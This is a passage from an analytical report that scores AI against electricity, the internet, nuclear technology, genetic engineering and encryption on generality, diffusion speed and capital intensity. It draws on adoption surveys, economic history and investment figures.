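The simplest solution is to score every technology as it is today, because there is plenty of evidence and nobody has to guess about the future. But LLMs have been in wide public use for about four years and electricity for well over a century, so electricity looks more general partly because people have had longer to invent things that run on it.

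Another solution is to match stages by comparing AI now with electricity at a similar age, but it is hard to decide when each technology began. If AI means LLMs available to the public from 2022, the right comparison is electricity in the mid-1880s, a few years after the first public power stations opened. If AI began in 1956, the right comparison is electricity in the early 1950s, when most homes in rich countries already had it.

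Scorers could match technologies by maturity instead of age. Tucker distinguished technologies that are under development, have a prototype, have recently come onto the market or are widely available. Chatbots are widely available, but a system that matches humans at most tasks is still under development, so AI's maturity again depends on the unit being scored.

Stage matching also discards evidence about what a technology became. In 1949, four years after Hiroshima, nobody had built the megaton weapons that Kennedy talked about in 1963. An estimate of the most destruction nuclear weapons could cause would have been far too low if it were based on the bombs of 1949, and a similar estimate based on today's AI could be too low for the same reason.

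The remaining option is to score AI as it is expected to be when it matures. This compares one developed technology with another, but the score is then a forecast, and the forecaster may assume the conclusion in making it. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disputes over whether AI will transform society rest partly on the time frame people choose and the path they assume technology will follow. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, believes that each technology eventually levels off but that a succession of new ones keeps overall progress exponential. Someone who agrees will give mature AI much higher scores than someone who expects today's methods to level off without a successor, even if the two agree completely about what AI can do now.

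Long-range forecasts also tend to be less accurate than short-range ones. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) analysed forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about events over the following 5, 10 and 25 years. It covered slow-changing subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance. Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear proliferation but not on changes to national borders, and accuracy fell faster on subjects where specialists had no advantage in shorter-range forecasts. AI changes much faster than borders do, so a score for its mature form should be a range, such as 2 to 4, rather than a single number.

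### Dating the scores and redoing them

A scorer can use different dates for different attributes, as long as the same rule applies to every technology within each attribute. Diffusion speed suits stage matching, because the scorer can count the years from a technology's launch to a given level of use. For the other attributes, it is reasonable to score the comparison cases on their record so far and AI as it stands today, with AI's expected mature form in a separate row.

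Scorers should record the date of each score, the date of the latest evidence and the form of the technology scored. An entry might read "autonomy of LLM agents on public sale, scored December 2026, evidence to November 2026". Without those details, a later reader can't tell whether two scorers disagreed or were looking at different systems.

Tucker called the scores for synthetic biology a "snapshot in time" that would need revisiting. The report also quotes the arms-control scholar Nicholas Sims, who wanted the scientific reviews under the Biological Weapons Convention to happen every year instead of every five years. Scorers should review AI's scores at least once a year, and sooner if a fact behind a score stops being true. The codebook can list those facts in advance. For example, if a low autonomy score depends on agents failing at tasks that take a person a day, the scorer should redo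 it as soon as agents start to succeed at them.

Scorers should keep the old scores when they make new ones. If they also change a codebook rule, they should apply the new rule to the comparison cases as well. Otherwise, the rule change could look like a change in AI.

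## Scoring generality

Economists study generality under the heading of general-purpose technologies. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out three tests for such a technology in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, a 1992 working paper published as a journal article in 1995. The technology must be pervasive, meaning that many industries use it as an input. It must have plenty of room for technical improvement. Progress in it must also make research more productive in the industries that use it, which they call innovational complementarity. They suggested that the steam engine and the electric motor had played this role and that computers might be playing it now.

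Factory electrification illustrates complementarity. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe 2021) explains that replacing a steam engine with an electric motor saved very little energy. The large gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor, which also required better machine tools and electric storage.

Ding and Dafoe divide pervasiveness into range and variety. A technology has range if many industries and people use it, and variety if it does many different things. A computer has both, while a screw has only range, because people use screws almost everywhere but always to fasten things together.

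Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar listed history's general-purpose technologies in a 2005 book, and *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne et al., 2025) gives an adapted version with 16 entries. It begins with the domestication of plants, writing, iron, the waterwheel, the three-masted sailing ship and printing. The later entries are the factory system, the steam engine, the railway, the internal combustion engine, electricity, the motor vehicle, mass production, lean production, the computer and the internet. Several of these are ways of organising work, not devices. The sailing ship had effects beyond transport, since it led to the joint-stock company, which merchants used to pay for long voyages. Nuclear technology and encryption are not on the list.

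### Patents, job advertisements and tasks

One of the three common ways to measure generality is to count the fields in which a technology's patents are cited, as in the index that Hötte and colleagues applied to AI. Of the three measures, only patents cover electricity's early years, but they miss unpatented uses, such as a teacher planning lessons with a chatbot.

Another measure is the share of job advertisements that ask for skills in the technology. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne et al., 2026) cites figures from Lightcast, which collects job postings. In May 2026, 31% of postings in the information sector mentioned AI skills, up from 10% in 2021, but the average across all sectors was only 7%. Job advertisements probably understate the generality of a technology that is easy to use, so AI is probably less concentrated in one industry than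 these figures suggest. Employers mostly advertise for scarce skills, and an accountant needs little training to ask a chatbot a question.

The third measure is task exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could help with. Researchers usually start from O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Labor Department that breaks occupations into tasks, and judge each task. These judgements can differ a lot. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) compares a benchmark set of labels with a re-estimated one. The new estimates round down to "not exposed" for 535 tasks that the benchmark treats as directly exposed, and for another 3,149 that it treats as exposed if the AI has extra tools. These tasks include announcing flight delays and presenting a case to a jury. An LLM could draft the lawyer's speech, but the lawyer still has to deliver it in person, so a scorer could defend either label.

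Exposure is also only a prediction of use. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, compared several exposure scores with a survey of what workers actually do. Individual scores explained between 5% and 53% of the variation in use across occupations. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis (2026) gives some of the largest errors in a column about the survey. Exposure scores implied that 61% of medical secretaries would use AI, but 16.8% did, perhaps because they handle private records. Among laundry and dry-cleaning workers, 49% used it, about double the prediction.

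### How widely people use generative AI

Evidence of actual use, where it exists, is therefore better than exposure. Bick and colleagues surveyed nearly 14,000 US workers between August 2025 and May 2026. They showed each worker the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they did and which ones generative AI helped with. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used it, but a majority used it in only 40%. Fewer than 3% of tasks were ones where most of the people doing them used AI, and nobody reported using it to drive a truck or collect samples from patients.

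Companies' own records show a similar pattern. *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand et al., 2026) analysed nearly 15 million interactions with Google's AI products from two weeks in April 2026. It found work-related use in 68% of occupations, which employ about 88% of US workers, but in the median occupation with any use, that use covered only 21% of tasks. Nearly a third of heavily physical occupations showed no use, although mechanics sent photographs of wiring and worn parts. The sample left out most use by large companies, so it may miss some kinds of work. *Working with AI* (2025), based on conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, explains the breadth of use by the fact that most occupations involve some handling of information.

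Chat records can understate how varied AI's uses are. Bick and colleagues note that the software that sorts conversations usually has no information about the user's occupation, so it puts very different work under the same generic label. More than 15% of the ChatGPT conversations in one dataset were classified as editing documents, a task that O*NET lists only for occupations employing 2.4% of workers. Most people who edit do so as part of other work, such as preparing a legal document or a research report. In three sets of chat records, the ten most common tasks made up 46% to 61% of use, compared with 22% in the survey.

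Census Bureau research reported by TechInformed found that 57% of US firms using AI used it in only one to three business functions. About half (52%) used it for sales and marketing, 45% for strategy and business development, and 41% for IT. Such narrow use within firms is compatible with a high score for generality, because a general-purpose technology can have many uses across an economy without any one firm adopting them all.

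The evidence shows that AI use is broad but shallow. Only the breadth should affect the generality score, because the number of workers in each occupation who have adopted AI belongs under diffusion speed. Bender's warning about adding up unrelated programs doesn't undermine the finding of breadth, since nearly all of these figures concern generative AI, mostly chatbots.

### The dynamo and the microscope

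Baily and colleagues (2025) ask whether generative AI is more like the light bulb, the dynamo or the microscope. Light bulbs made workplaces safer and more productive, but the extra growth ended once everyone had them. The dynamo, which generates electricity, is their example of a general-purpose technology because it kept leading to other improvements, such as new factory layouts. The microscope is an "invention in the method of invention", meaning one that makes research more efficient.

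In their 2026 article, Baily and colleagues find "suggestive evidence" that generative AI belongs with both the dynamo and the microscope. The case for the dynamo is strong. Generative AI is widely used and has led to many further inventions, including coding assistants and agents that handle medical paperwork. The core technology is also getting cheaper. By their figures, the price of a given amount of computing on a graphics chip fell by a factor of almost 60 between 2007 and 2024.

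The paper's evidence for comparing AI to the microscope, as a tool for research, is weaker. An index of AI-related US patents rose by about 50%, but it reached that level in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. Those patents also measure research into AI more than research done with it. The number of public companies mentioning AI in connection with research jumped in 2023, but only to about 60 a quarter.

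If AI is a method of invention, it would affect research sooner. A general-purpose technology raises productivity through the industries that adopt it, and they first have to redesign products, retrain staff and reorganise, which took decades with electricity. A method of invention can help a laboratory as soon as the laboratory starts using it, even if no other industry has changed. Faster research may also produce better research tools, which can speed up research further. The rest of the economy would still have to adopt whatever the laboratories discovered, so faster research might not raise economic growth straight away.

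The best evidence on AI's use in science comes from *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), which combined Google's usage data with a survey of more than 600 scientists and an inventory of over 2,600 specialised models. Nearly half of the scientists used AI every day. On average they said it saved them almost seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. But they also reported spending a lot of time checking AI's output and having a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. AI had sped up analysis more than experiments, so experiments now held up more of the work. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that tasks that AI may not yet do well still limit discovery. If so, the gains should come soonest in fields that need few physical experiments.

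Codreanu and colleagues also found that scientists use LLMs for coding, general analysis and writing, and specialised models for predictions in a particular field, such as the structure of a protein. A score for LLMs alone should therefore leave out the protein models' achievements.

In *Science at the Frontier*, a study by OpenAI and university researchers, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academics on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's messages. Most office workers also read and write, so this use fits the general-purpose label at least as well as the other one. Some requests were closer to invention, though. Scientists exploring research directions often asked the AI to propose what to investigate.

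A technology can speed up research without being general. The microscope transformed parts of science but has few uses elsewhere, so it would score low on generality. A codebook should record in a separate note whether a technology speeds up research, rather than adding points for generality.

### Electricity in war

Generality also affects how a technology changes warfare. Ding and Dafoe argue that much of the writing on AI and military power treats AI as a narrow advance, like nuclear weapons or aircraft carriers. Nuclear fission had few military applications beyond the bomb, although the bomb's effects on strategy were complicated. Electricity had many more military uses. Navies used it for searchlights and for firing a ship's guns together, armies used it for the telegraph, and both later depended on radio and radar. It also made factories more productive, so they could make more weapons.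 Most of electricity's effect on warfare came from this range of uses rather than from a single decisive weapon.

Ding and Dafoe infer that a general-purpose technology favours countries with a broad industrial base in that technology, and test this by comparing Britain with Russia before and during the First World War. The Russian military sponsored electrical research, trained scientists and was good at making electric mines. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and too few skilled workers, and its army was badly short of signalling equipment. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, the Germans had access to the Russian army's marching orders, and the Russians suffered a massive defeat.

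Russia was poorer than Britain, which might explain the gap without any theory about generality. Ding and Dafoe therefore looked at submarines, a narrower technology, and found that Russia came much closer to matching Britain. The check is clever but imperfect, because Russian submarines ran partly on electricity and depended on Germany for engines. It is also a single historical case, as they acknowledge.

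They expect AI's biggest military effects to come less from autonomous weapons than from many improvements in logistics, intelligence, communications and manufacturing. They also expect a large supply of ordinary AI engineers to matter more than a few star researchers. Scholars who agree that AI is general can still disagree about who will benefit. Daniel Drezner argues that general-purpose technologies spread quickly from leading countries to laggards because private companies develop them and the fixed costs are low, which would narrow military gaps.

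Ding and Dafoe's argument is a good reason not to treat AI as only a weapon, but a general technology with thousands of ordinary uses could still have a catastrophic one. They themselves note that autonomy, which has its own score, sets some AI systems apart from electricity.

### Whether the category is too loose

Some economic historians doubt that "general-purpose technology" is a useful category. Ding and Dafoe cite one critic, Alexander Field, who questioned in a 2008 paper whether economic history needs the concept. Field called the concept a highly successful "meme" and surveyed scholars' lists of general-purpose technologies. Almost all the lists included steam, electricity and information technology, but scholars agreed much less about the rest.

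Experts disagree about whether the railway was a general-purpose technology. Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar list it as one, but Ding and Dafoe use it to illustrate how little even a major technology does if it is not general-purpose, citing Robert Fogel's finding that railways made no overwhelming contribution to US productive potential. Given this disagreement, calling AI general-purpose may not help a forecaster much. The claim that general-purpose technologies transform economies may also be circular, because historians may give the label only to technologies that turned out to do so.

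Defenders reply that the concept never implied a surge in productivity, since a general-purpose technology can keep growth going without one. Ding and Dafoe accept that the boundary is fuzzy and treat generality as a matter of degree. They think the tests still exclude some technologies, such as aircraft engines, which keep improving but have a limited variety of uses. A scorer can also avoid the circularity by measuring breadth of use before the economic effects are known, as the recent surveys of generative AI do.

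This reply is good enough for scoring, which only has to rank technologies roughly. It doesn't justify forecasting a date or a growth rate directly from the label. Field's objection is a sound reason to use generality as one of six attributes rather than as a reference class on its own.

### The scores

The scores below are for uses that exist now, and the AI being scored is LLMs available to the public.

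| Technology | Generality | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 4 | Powers light, heat, machines and communications in almost every industry |
| Internet | 4 | Carries almost any kind of information for almost any industry |
| Genetic engineering | 2 | Has several uses, mainly in medicine, farming and biological manufacturing |
| Nuclear technology | 1 | Has a few large uses, mainly weapons and power stations |
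| Encryption | 1 | Does one main job, protecting information, in many industries |
| AI (normal-technology scores) | 4 | Helps with many kinds of information work in most occupations |
| AI (transformative scores) | 4 | Does the same now, and may later do most of what people can do |

Encryption is the hardest to score because, like the screw, it is used in many places but with little variety. Banks, shops and hospitals all rely on it, so it would score 4 if range were enough. The codebook should require variety as well as range for a high score, which lowers encryption to 1. Someone who thinks that is too low could give it 3, which would narrow the gap between the scores for AI and encryption by two points.

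The normal-technology view is that AI will behave like earlier general-purpose technologies, while the transformative view is that it will soon act and improve itself largely on its own. People on both sides expect AI to affect nearly every industry, so it scores 4 for generality on both views. Generality adds nothing to AI's distance from electricity and the internet, two points to its distance from genetic engineering, and three to its distance from nuclear technology and encryption. It helps identify the past technology nearest to AI, but it can't explain why the two camps disagree about timelines and catastrophe.

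## Scoring the speed of diffusion

The two camps agree about AI's generality but disagree sharply about how fast it is spreading, partly because they measure different stages. The first stage is invention, when someone develops a new method. For example, Google researchers published the transformer, the neural-network design behind most LLMs, in 2017. Next comes a product that people can use, such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. First use is when a person or firm starts using the product, and intensity is how much they use it, measured for instance as a share of their working hours. Reorganisation comes last, when firms change jobs, buildings or procedures to suit the technology.

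*AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides by Narayanan, matches each stage with its own kind of evidence: standard tests of models for inventions, trials that measure how much products help professionals, surveys for early adoption, and economic statistics for later adaptation. Each stage also has its own obstacles, so a technology can move quickly through one and slowly through the next. An unreliable model delays products, for example, while laws and established ways of working delay reorganisation.

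### The first national survey

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) reported the first nationally representative US survey of generative AI use. About 5,000 people aged 18 to 64 answered online in August 2024, and 39.4% of them used generative AI. The survey copied the wording of questions that a government survey had asked about computers since 1984, so the results could be compared with those for earlier technologies. Three years after the IBM PC came out in 1981, 20% of people used a personal computer, and 20% used the internet two years after it opened to commercial traffic in 1995.

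The figures for intensity were much lower. Bick and colleagues asked workers how many days they had used generative AI in the past week and for how long each day. They estimated that it assisted 0.5% to 3.5% of all US work hours, and raised the range to 1% to 5% after adding a second survey from November 2024.

AI's lead over the personal computer came mostly from use outside work. On the job, 27% of workers used generative AI after two years, and 25% used computers after three. Outside work, the figures were 34% and 5%. One likely reason is that computers were expensive, while anyone with a phone could try ChatGPT for free.

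The 2024 figures were too low. The survey had first asked people whether they had heard of generative AI, and those who said no skipped the remaining questions. In August 2025 Bick and colleagues randomly gave some people a version that asked about use first. In that group 88.4% said they had heard of generative AI, compared with 79.6% of those given the old version. Some people given the old version may have said no to finish sooner. Correcting for this added five or six percentage points to the 2024 figures, so the estimate for August 2024 is now 45%.

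### The figures for 2026

By May 2026, 62% of US adults under 65 used generative AI, according to the same researchers' column for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Use at work has grown less smoothly. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, a quarterly series by Bick, Blandin and Deming, shows that the share of workers using generative AI fell from 33% to 31% in late 2024 and then rose every quarter to 45%.

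The share of work hours assisted by generative AI is also growing, but from a low base. The St. Louis Fed's *Does generative AI save time at work?* puts it at 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026, up from 4.1% about seven quarters earlier. Workers thought generative AI saved them 2.2% of their hours, up from 1.6%. All these figures are workers' own estimates. The 4.1% is above the range first published for 2024, so only the newer series can show a trend.

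Other surveys give broadly similar results. Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* reports Gallup's finding that 52% of US workers used AI in their jobs in the second quarter of 2026, but only 15% used it daily. However, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* compares three surveys of use at work and finds that one shows use falling.

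Firms appear to have adopted AI more slowly than individuals. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% of firms and 41% of workers used AI in late 2025. Many employees use a chatbot whether or not their employer has adopted one, and most firms are small. In the Census Bureau's survey of businesses, use rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Willison (2026) calculated in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that use had reached 40.7% among firms with at least 250 employees. Later figures may not be comparable, because an executive order led the bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the survey question from 19 October.

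Microsoft estimated that 18.8% of the world's working-age people used AI in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 33.0% in the United States and 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *微软报告* (2026). The US figure is little more than half of what Bick and colleagues found, so the two methods count users differently. OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 1.2 billion in December 2026, though only about one in twelve paid for it, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*.

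### The electric motor's forty-year delay

The economic historian Paul David described a long gap between first use and reorganisation in a 1990 paper, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station in New York in 1882. By David's figures, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories in 1899, and 3% of homes had electric light. Both shares took roughly two more decades to reach half. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, cite David's analysis for a delay of nearly 40 years between Edison's station and the gains in productivity.

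The delay came from the way factories used power. A steam engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried the motion from the shaft to each machine. An owner who only swapped the engine for one big motor still had the shaft, the belts and a building designed around them. The large gains came only with separate motors, which let owners arrange the machines in the order of the work. The change also meant giving workers more autonomy, and hiring and training them differently. Each industry had to experiment to find out what worked.

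David's history is good evidence that a useful technology can take decades to deliver its benefits, but weaker evidence that AI will take as long. Factory owners had money invested in steam plants that still ran well. An office can adopt a chatbot without replacing its building, though it may have to change who checks the work and who is responsible for mistakes.

Long lags were common for other technologies as well. Using data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries, Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) estimated that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, and that newer technologies arrived sooner. Their figure measures how long a technology took to reach a country, including the poor countries that waited longest, while David's 40 years measures how long a country that already had the technology waited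 for results. AI has been exceptionally quick by Comin and Hobijn's measure, since people in most of the world could use LLMs within a few years of the transformer's invention, but it could still be slow to produce the results David measured.

### Typical users or the boldest ones

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to transform the economy over decades, argue that diffusion means use, not availability. A company can put a new product on billions of devices overnight, but people still need time to change their habits and learn where the product fails. They therefore reject the popular claim that generative AI has spread faster than personal computers did, because it ignores hours of use and the price of a computer. They think generative AI may even have spread more slowly, depending on the measure. Their objection about hours is strong, but the one about price is weaker, because a low price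 is one reason a technology spreads fast, and a score for speed should include that effect.

"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that adoption will be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. An earlier paper, "Against Predictive Optimization", listed about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or make an insurance claim. Most relied on statistical methods that were decades old. "AI as Normal Technology" also describes a tool from the company Epic for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made.

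*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a reply from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to start rapidly improving itself within about ten years. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious adopters, when the most aggressive ones set the pace. A hospital needs meetings, a contract and training sessions to adopt a sepsis tool, but a doctor who wants a second look at a treatment plan can just type it into a chatbot. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and surveys in which 62% of programmers used AI to help write code and 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. It adds that "all of these numbers are the lowest they will ever be".

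The AI Futures Project also objects to counting hours of use, because a brief use can have large effects. It cites the suspicion that a US official got the formula for the 2025 tariffs from a chatbot, which the government denies. In the group's scenario, AI matters mostly because AI companies, governments and armed forces adopt it, and AI companies can use their own models immediately.

The figure for doctors needs some caution because "clinical decisions" could cover anything from making a diagnosis to checking a dose.

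Newer evidence supports the AI Futures Project's view that professionals take up AI readily. The column for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis puts use among computer programmers at around 80%. Workers who have used generative AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks, which suggests that people will use it more as they gain experience. Kent Applied reports that use among health care and social assistance businesses rose from 18.1% to 27.6% in less than a year, slightly ahead of businesses as a whole, though the question covers office work as well as treatment. The boldest firms are also well ahead of the rest. In OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026), the top tenth of its business customers by usage generated 8.3 times as much AI output per user as typical firms, and the gap was widening.

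Narayanan and Kapoor can point to how little has changed inside most firms. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of their firms used AI, the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. They did expect effects over the next three, including a 1.4% rise in productivity. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that in the winter of 2025–26, 95.7% of US firms told the Census Bureau that AI had not changed how many people they employed, about the same share as two years earlier, when far fewer firms used it. Workers also show caution about dangerous errors, using AI less than its abilities would predict for prescribing treatments and for checking that documents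 comply with rules.

Professionals have started using AI about as quickly as the AI Futures Project says, and firms have reorganised about as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. National surveys can't settle whether the boldest adopters set the pace, because a handful of AI companies barely affect a national average. Whether they do depends on the outcome being forecast. A forecast of productivity across the economy should rely on hours of use and reorganisation, but a forecast of how soon AI could speed up AI research should rely on evidence from the companies doing that research.

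### Four start dates for AI

Any measure of speed also needs a start date. Suppose the codebook scores a technology by how many years it takes to reach half of its possible users: 4 for up to five years, 3 for up to 15, 2 for up to 30, 1 for up to 60, and 0 for anything slower. The table applies this rule to generative AI in the United States, where the share of adults using it passed half between August 2024 and May 2026. The average annual gain is the 62% of adults who used it in 2026 divided by the years since the start date.

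| Start date | Event | Years to 2026 | Average gain per year (percentage points) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | The Dartmouth summer project | 70 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2012 | A neural network wins a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin | 14 | 4.4 | 3 |
| 2017 | Publication of the transformer | 9 | 6.9 | 3 |
| 2022 | Release of ChatGPT | 4 | 15.5 | 4 |

The same 62% of adults can imply slow or fast diffusion, depending on the start date. The first row is the least fair because it counts from the start of AI as a whole but includes only users of generative AI. Many people had used older kinds of AI, such as spam filters, long before 2022. The 2012 and 2017 dates mark inventions, so counting from them includes years when researchers had the method but the public had no product.

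Bick and colleagues count from the first mass-market product, which gives 2022 for generative AI, 1981 for personal computers and 1995 for the internet. This is a sensible rule, but people can disagree about how to apply it. As Bick and colleagues point out, three popular home computers went on sale in 1977. Counting from then, computers took seven years to reach 20% of people instead of three. Bick and colleagues also say they chose the dates partly by asking ChatGPT.

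AI and the technologies it is compared with should be timed from the same stage of development. Timed from 1995, the internet reached about 60% of Americans in seven years, which earns a 3. Timed from 1969, when its forerunner ARPANET connected its first computers, it took more than 30 years and would get a 1. Electricity would drop from 1 to 0 if timed from 1831, when Michael Faraday discovered how to generate a current. A forecaster who dates AI from 1956 and the internet from 1995 will find AI slow only because the two dates mark different stages.

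### The scores

The scores below measure diffusion from when the first product went on general sale, where there was one. The scores for nuclear technology, genetic engineering and encryption rely more on judgement because their possible users are harder to identify.

| Technology | Diffusion speed | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1 | Took about 40 years to reach half of US homes and half of factory power |
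| Internet | 3 | Reached most Americans about seven years after opening to commercial traffic |
| Nuclear technology | 0 | Only ten countries have built weapons and about thirty run power stations, after some eighty years |
| Genetic engineering | 2 | Took about two decades from the first engineered medicine to most US maize and soybean fields, and longer elsewhere |
| Encryption | 3 | Reached most internet users within about a decade of its arrival in web browsers |
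| AI (normal-technology scores) | 1 | Assists a small share of work hours, and few firms have reorganised around it |
| AI (transformative scores) | 4 | Reached most US adults within four years of ChatGPT |

Nuclear weapons have spread to far fewer than half of the world's countries, though someone who asks only whether they have spread at all might give nuclear technology a score of 1.

The transformative score of 4 follows directly from the rule. The normal-technology score of 1 depends on using the share of hours instead of the share of people, and on assuming that this share grows by a constant amount each year. The share of US work hours that generative AI assists rose by 2.2 percentage points in about seven quarters, or roughly 1.3 points a year. At that rate, it would reach half of all hours about 38 years after ChatGPT's release, very close to electricity's record. But the same two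 figures also fit a share that doubles about every 2.8 years, which would reach half about 12 years after ChatGPT's release and score 3. Two data points aren't enough to tell which curve is right. Adoption of new technologies often speeds up before it levels off, which supports the faster curve, but much physical work may never use a chatbot, and that would slow growth.

The normal-technology score for AI is also based on a stricter standard than the internet's score of 3, which includes anyone who went online, however briefly. A scorer who counts hours of use for AI should also count them for the internet, which would probably lower the internet's score and bring it closer to AI's.

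If AI scores 1 on this attribute, it matches electricity and is two points from the internet and encryption. If it scores 4, it is one point from the internet and encryption, three from electricity and four from nuclear technology.

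## Scoring capital intensity against the Manhattan Project, Apollo and chip plants

Capital intensity can mean at least four quantities, so a codebook that includes it has to specify whose costs count. Anyone can try a chatbot for free, for example, but the data centres behind it cost tens of billions of dollars.

| Quantity | What it measures | Figure for AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Project cost | One leading project | About $41 billion for a one-gigawatt campus |
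| Industry investment | Everything the industry invests in a year | About $840 billion in the United States |
| Entry cost | What a newcomer must spend to match the leaders | Uncertain, because newcomers can rent |
| Cost of use | What a user pays | Nothing for a basic chatbot |

The project cost comes from *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026). A campus is a group of data centres on one site, and a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Computing equipment accounts for about two thirds of the $41 billion, and buildings and power supply for the rest. The industry investment figure comes from the economist Jason Furman's *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) and covers data centres and the computers and communications equipment inside them.

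Training one model uses up only a small part of the value of a campus's equipment. Google says its servers generally last six years, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), a quarterly tally of technology companies' capital spending. A training run that occupied a whole one-gigawatt campus for three months would use about one twenty-fourth of that life, or a little over $1 billion worth of equipment. That figure excludes electricity, staff and failed experiments.

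Entry cost is the hardest of the four to estimate. Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI get much of their computing power through larger technology companies, which lenders trust more. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and has $131 billion on hand, but has committed to pay roughly $800 billion for computing. Reaching the frontier has therefore used only about $10 billion of its investors' money, partly because customers have paid for much of the rest. Staying there will cost far more, and a newcomer would start without revenue from customers.

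### Four expensive projects

The usual yardsticks for an expensive technology are the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and Apollo, which landed Americans on the Moon. In its 2009 comparison, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, the US Congressional Research Service put the Manhattan Project at $2.2 billion over five years and Apollo at $19.4 billion over fourteen.

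Most of the Manhattan Project's money went to industrial plants. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* breaks down the $1.89 billion spent by the end of 1945. Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which enriched uranium, took 63%, Hanford in Washington State, which made plutonium, took 21%, and Los Alamos, which designed the bombs, took 4%. Officials had originally expected to spend about $148 million by 1944. The project ended up costing about fifteen times that, though it also ran two years longer. A scorer who relied on the official estimate in 1942 would therefore have badly underrated its capital intensity.

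Converting old costs into today's dollars is imprecise. The Congressional Research Service put Apollo at $98 billion in 2008 dollars, or about $150 billion now, adjusted for consumer prices. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* gives $309 billion in 2025 dollars. It starts from a higher original cost of $25.8 billion, which includes facilities, salaries and overheads, and uses NASA's index for aerospace projects, which shows a much larger rise in prices than the consumer index. For the Manhattan Project, TechRadar's *The AI boom is now consuming more money than Apollo, the ISS* (2026) cites a Reuters figure of about $36 billion.

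Chip plants are a more recent example, and AI depends on them. In 2024 TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, planned to spend more than $65 billion on its first three plants in Arizona, or about $22 billion each. The US government offered the company up to $6.6 billion in grants.

| Project | Original cost | Today's dollars | Share of US GDP in the peak year | Years | Who paid |
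|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | $2.2 billion | About $36 billion | 0.4% | 1942–46 | US government |
| Apollo | $19.4–25.8 billion | About $150–309 billion | 0.4% | 1960–73 | US government |
| Leading-edge chip plant | About $22 billion | About the same | Under 0.1% | About four | A company, with government grants |
| One-gigawatt AI campus | About $41 billion | The same | About 0.1%, if built in a year | Roughly one to three | Technology companies, lenders and other investors |
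| All US data-centre investment | About $840 billion a year | The same | 2.5% so far | Still growing | Technology companies, lenders and other investors |

### How the ranking changes

One AI campus costs slightly more than the Manhattan Project in today's dollars, but about an eighth as much relative to the size of the economy. The campus costs 0.12% of one year's US GDP, whereas the Manhattan Project's $2.2 billion was about 1% of US GDP in 1945.

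The gap between the two government projects also depends on the measure. By the Congressional Research Service's figures, Apollo cost more than four times as much as the Manhattan Project after inflation, but less than twice as much per year. Their peak shares of GDP were equal. As a share of federal spending, Apollo peaked at 2.2% and the Manhattan Project at 1%, mainly because the war had enlarged the federal budget. By Brookings' figures, the United States spent about three times as much on tanks as on the bomb.

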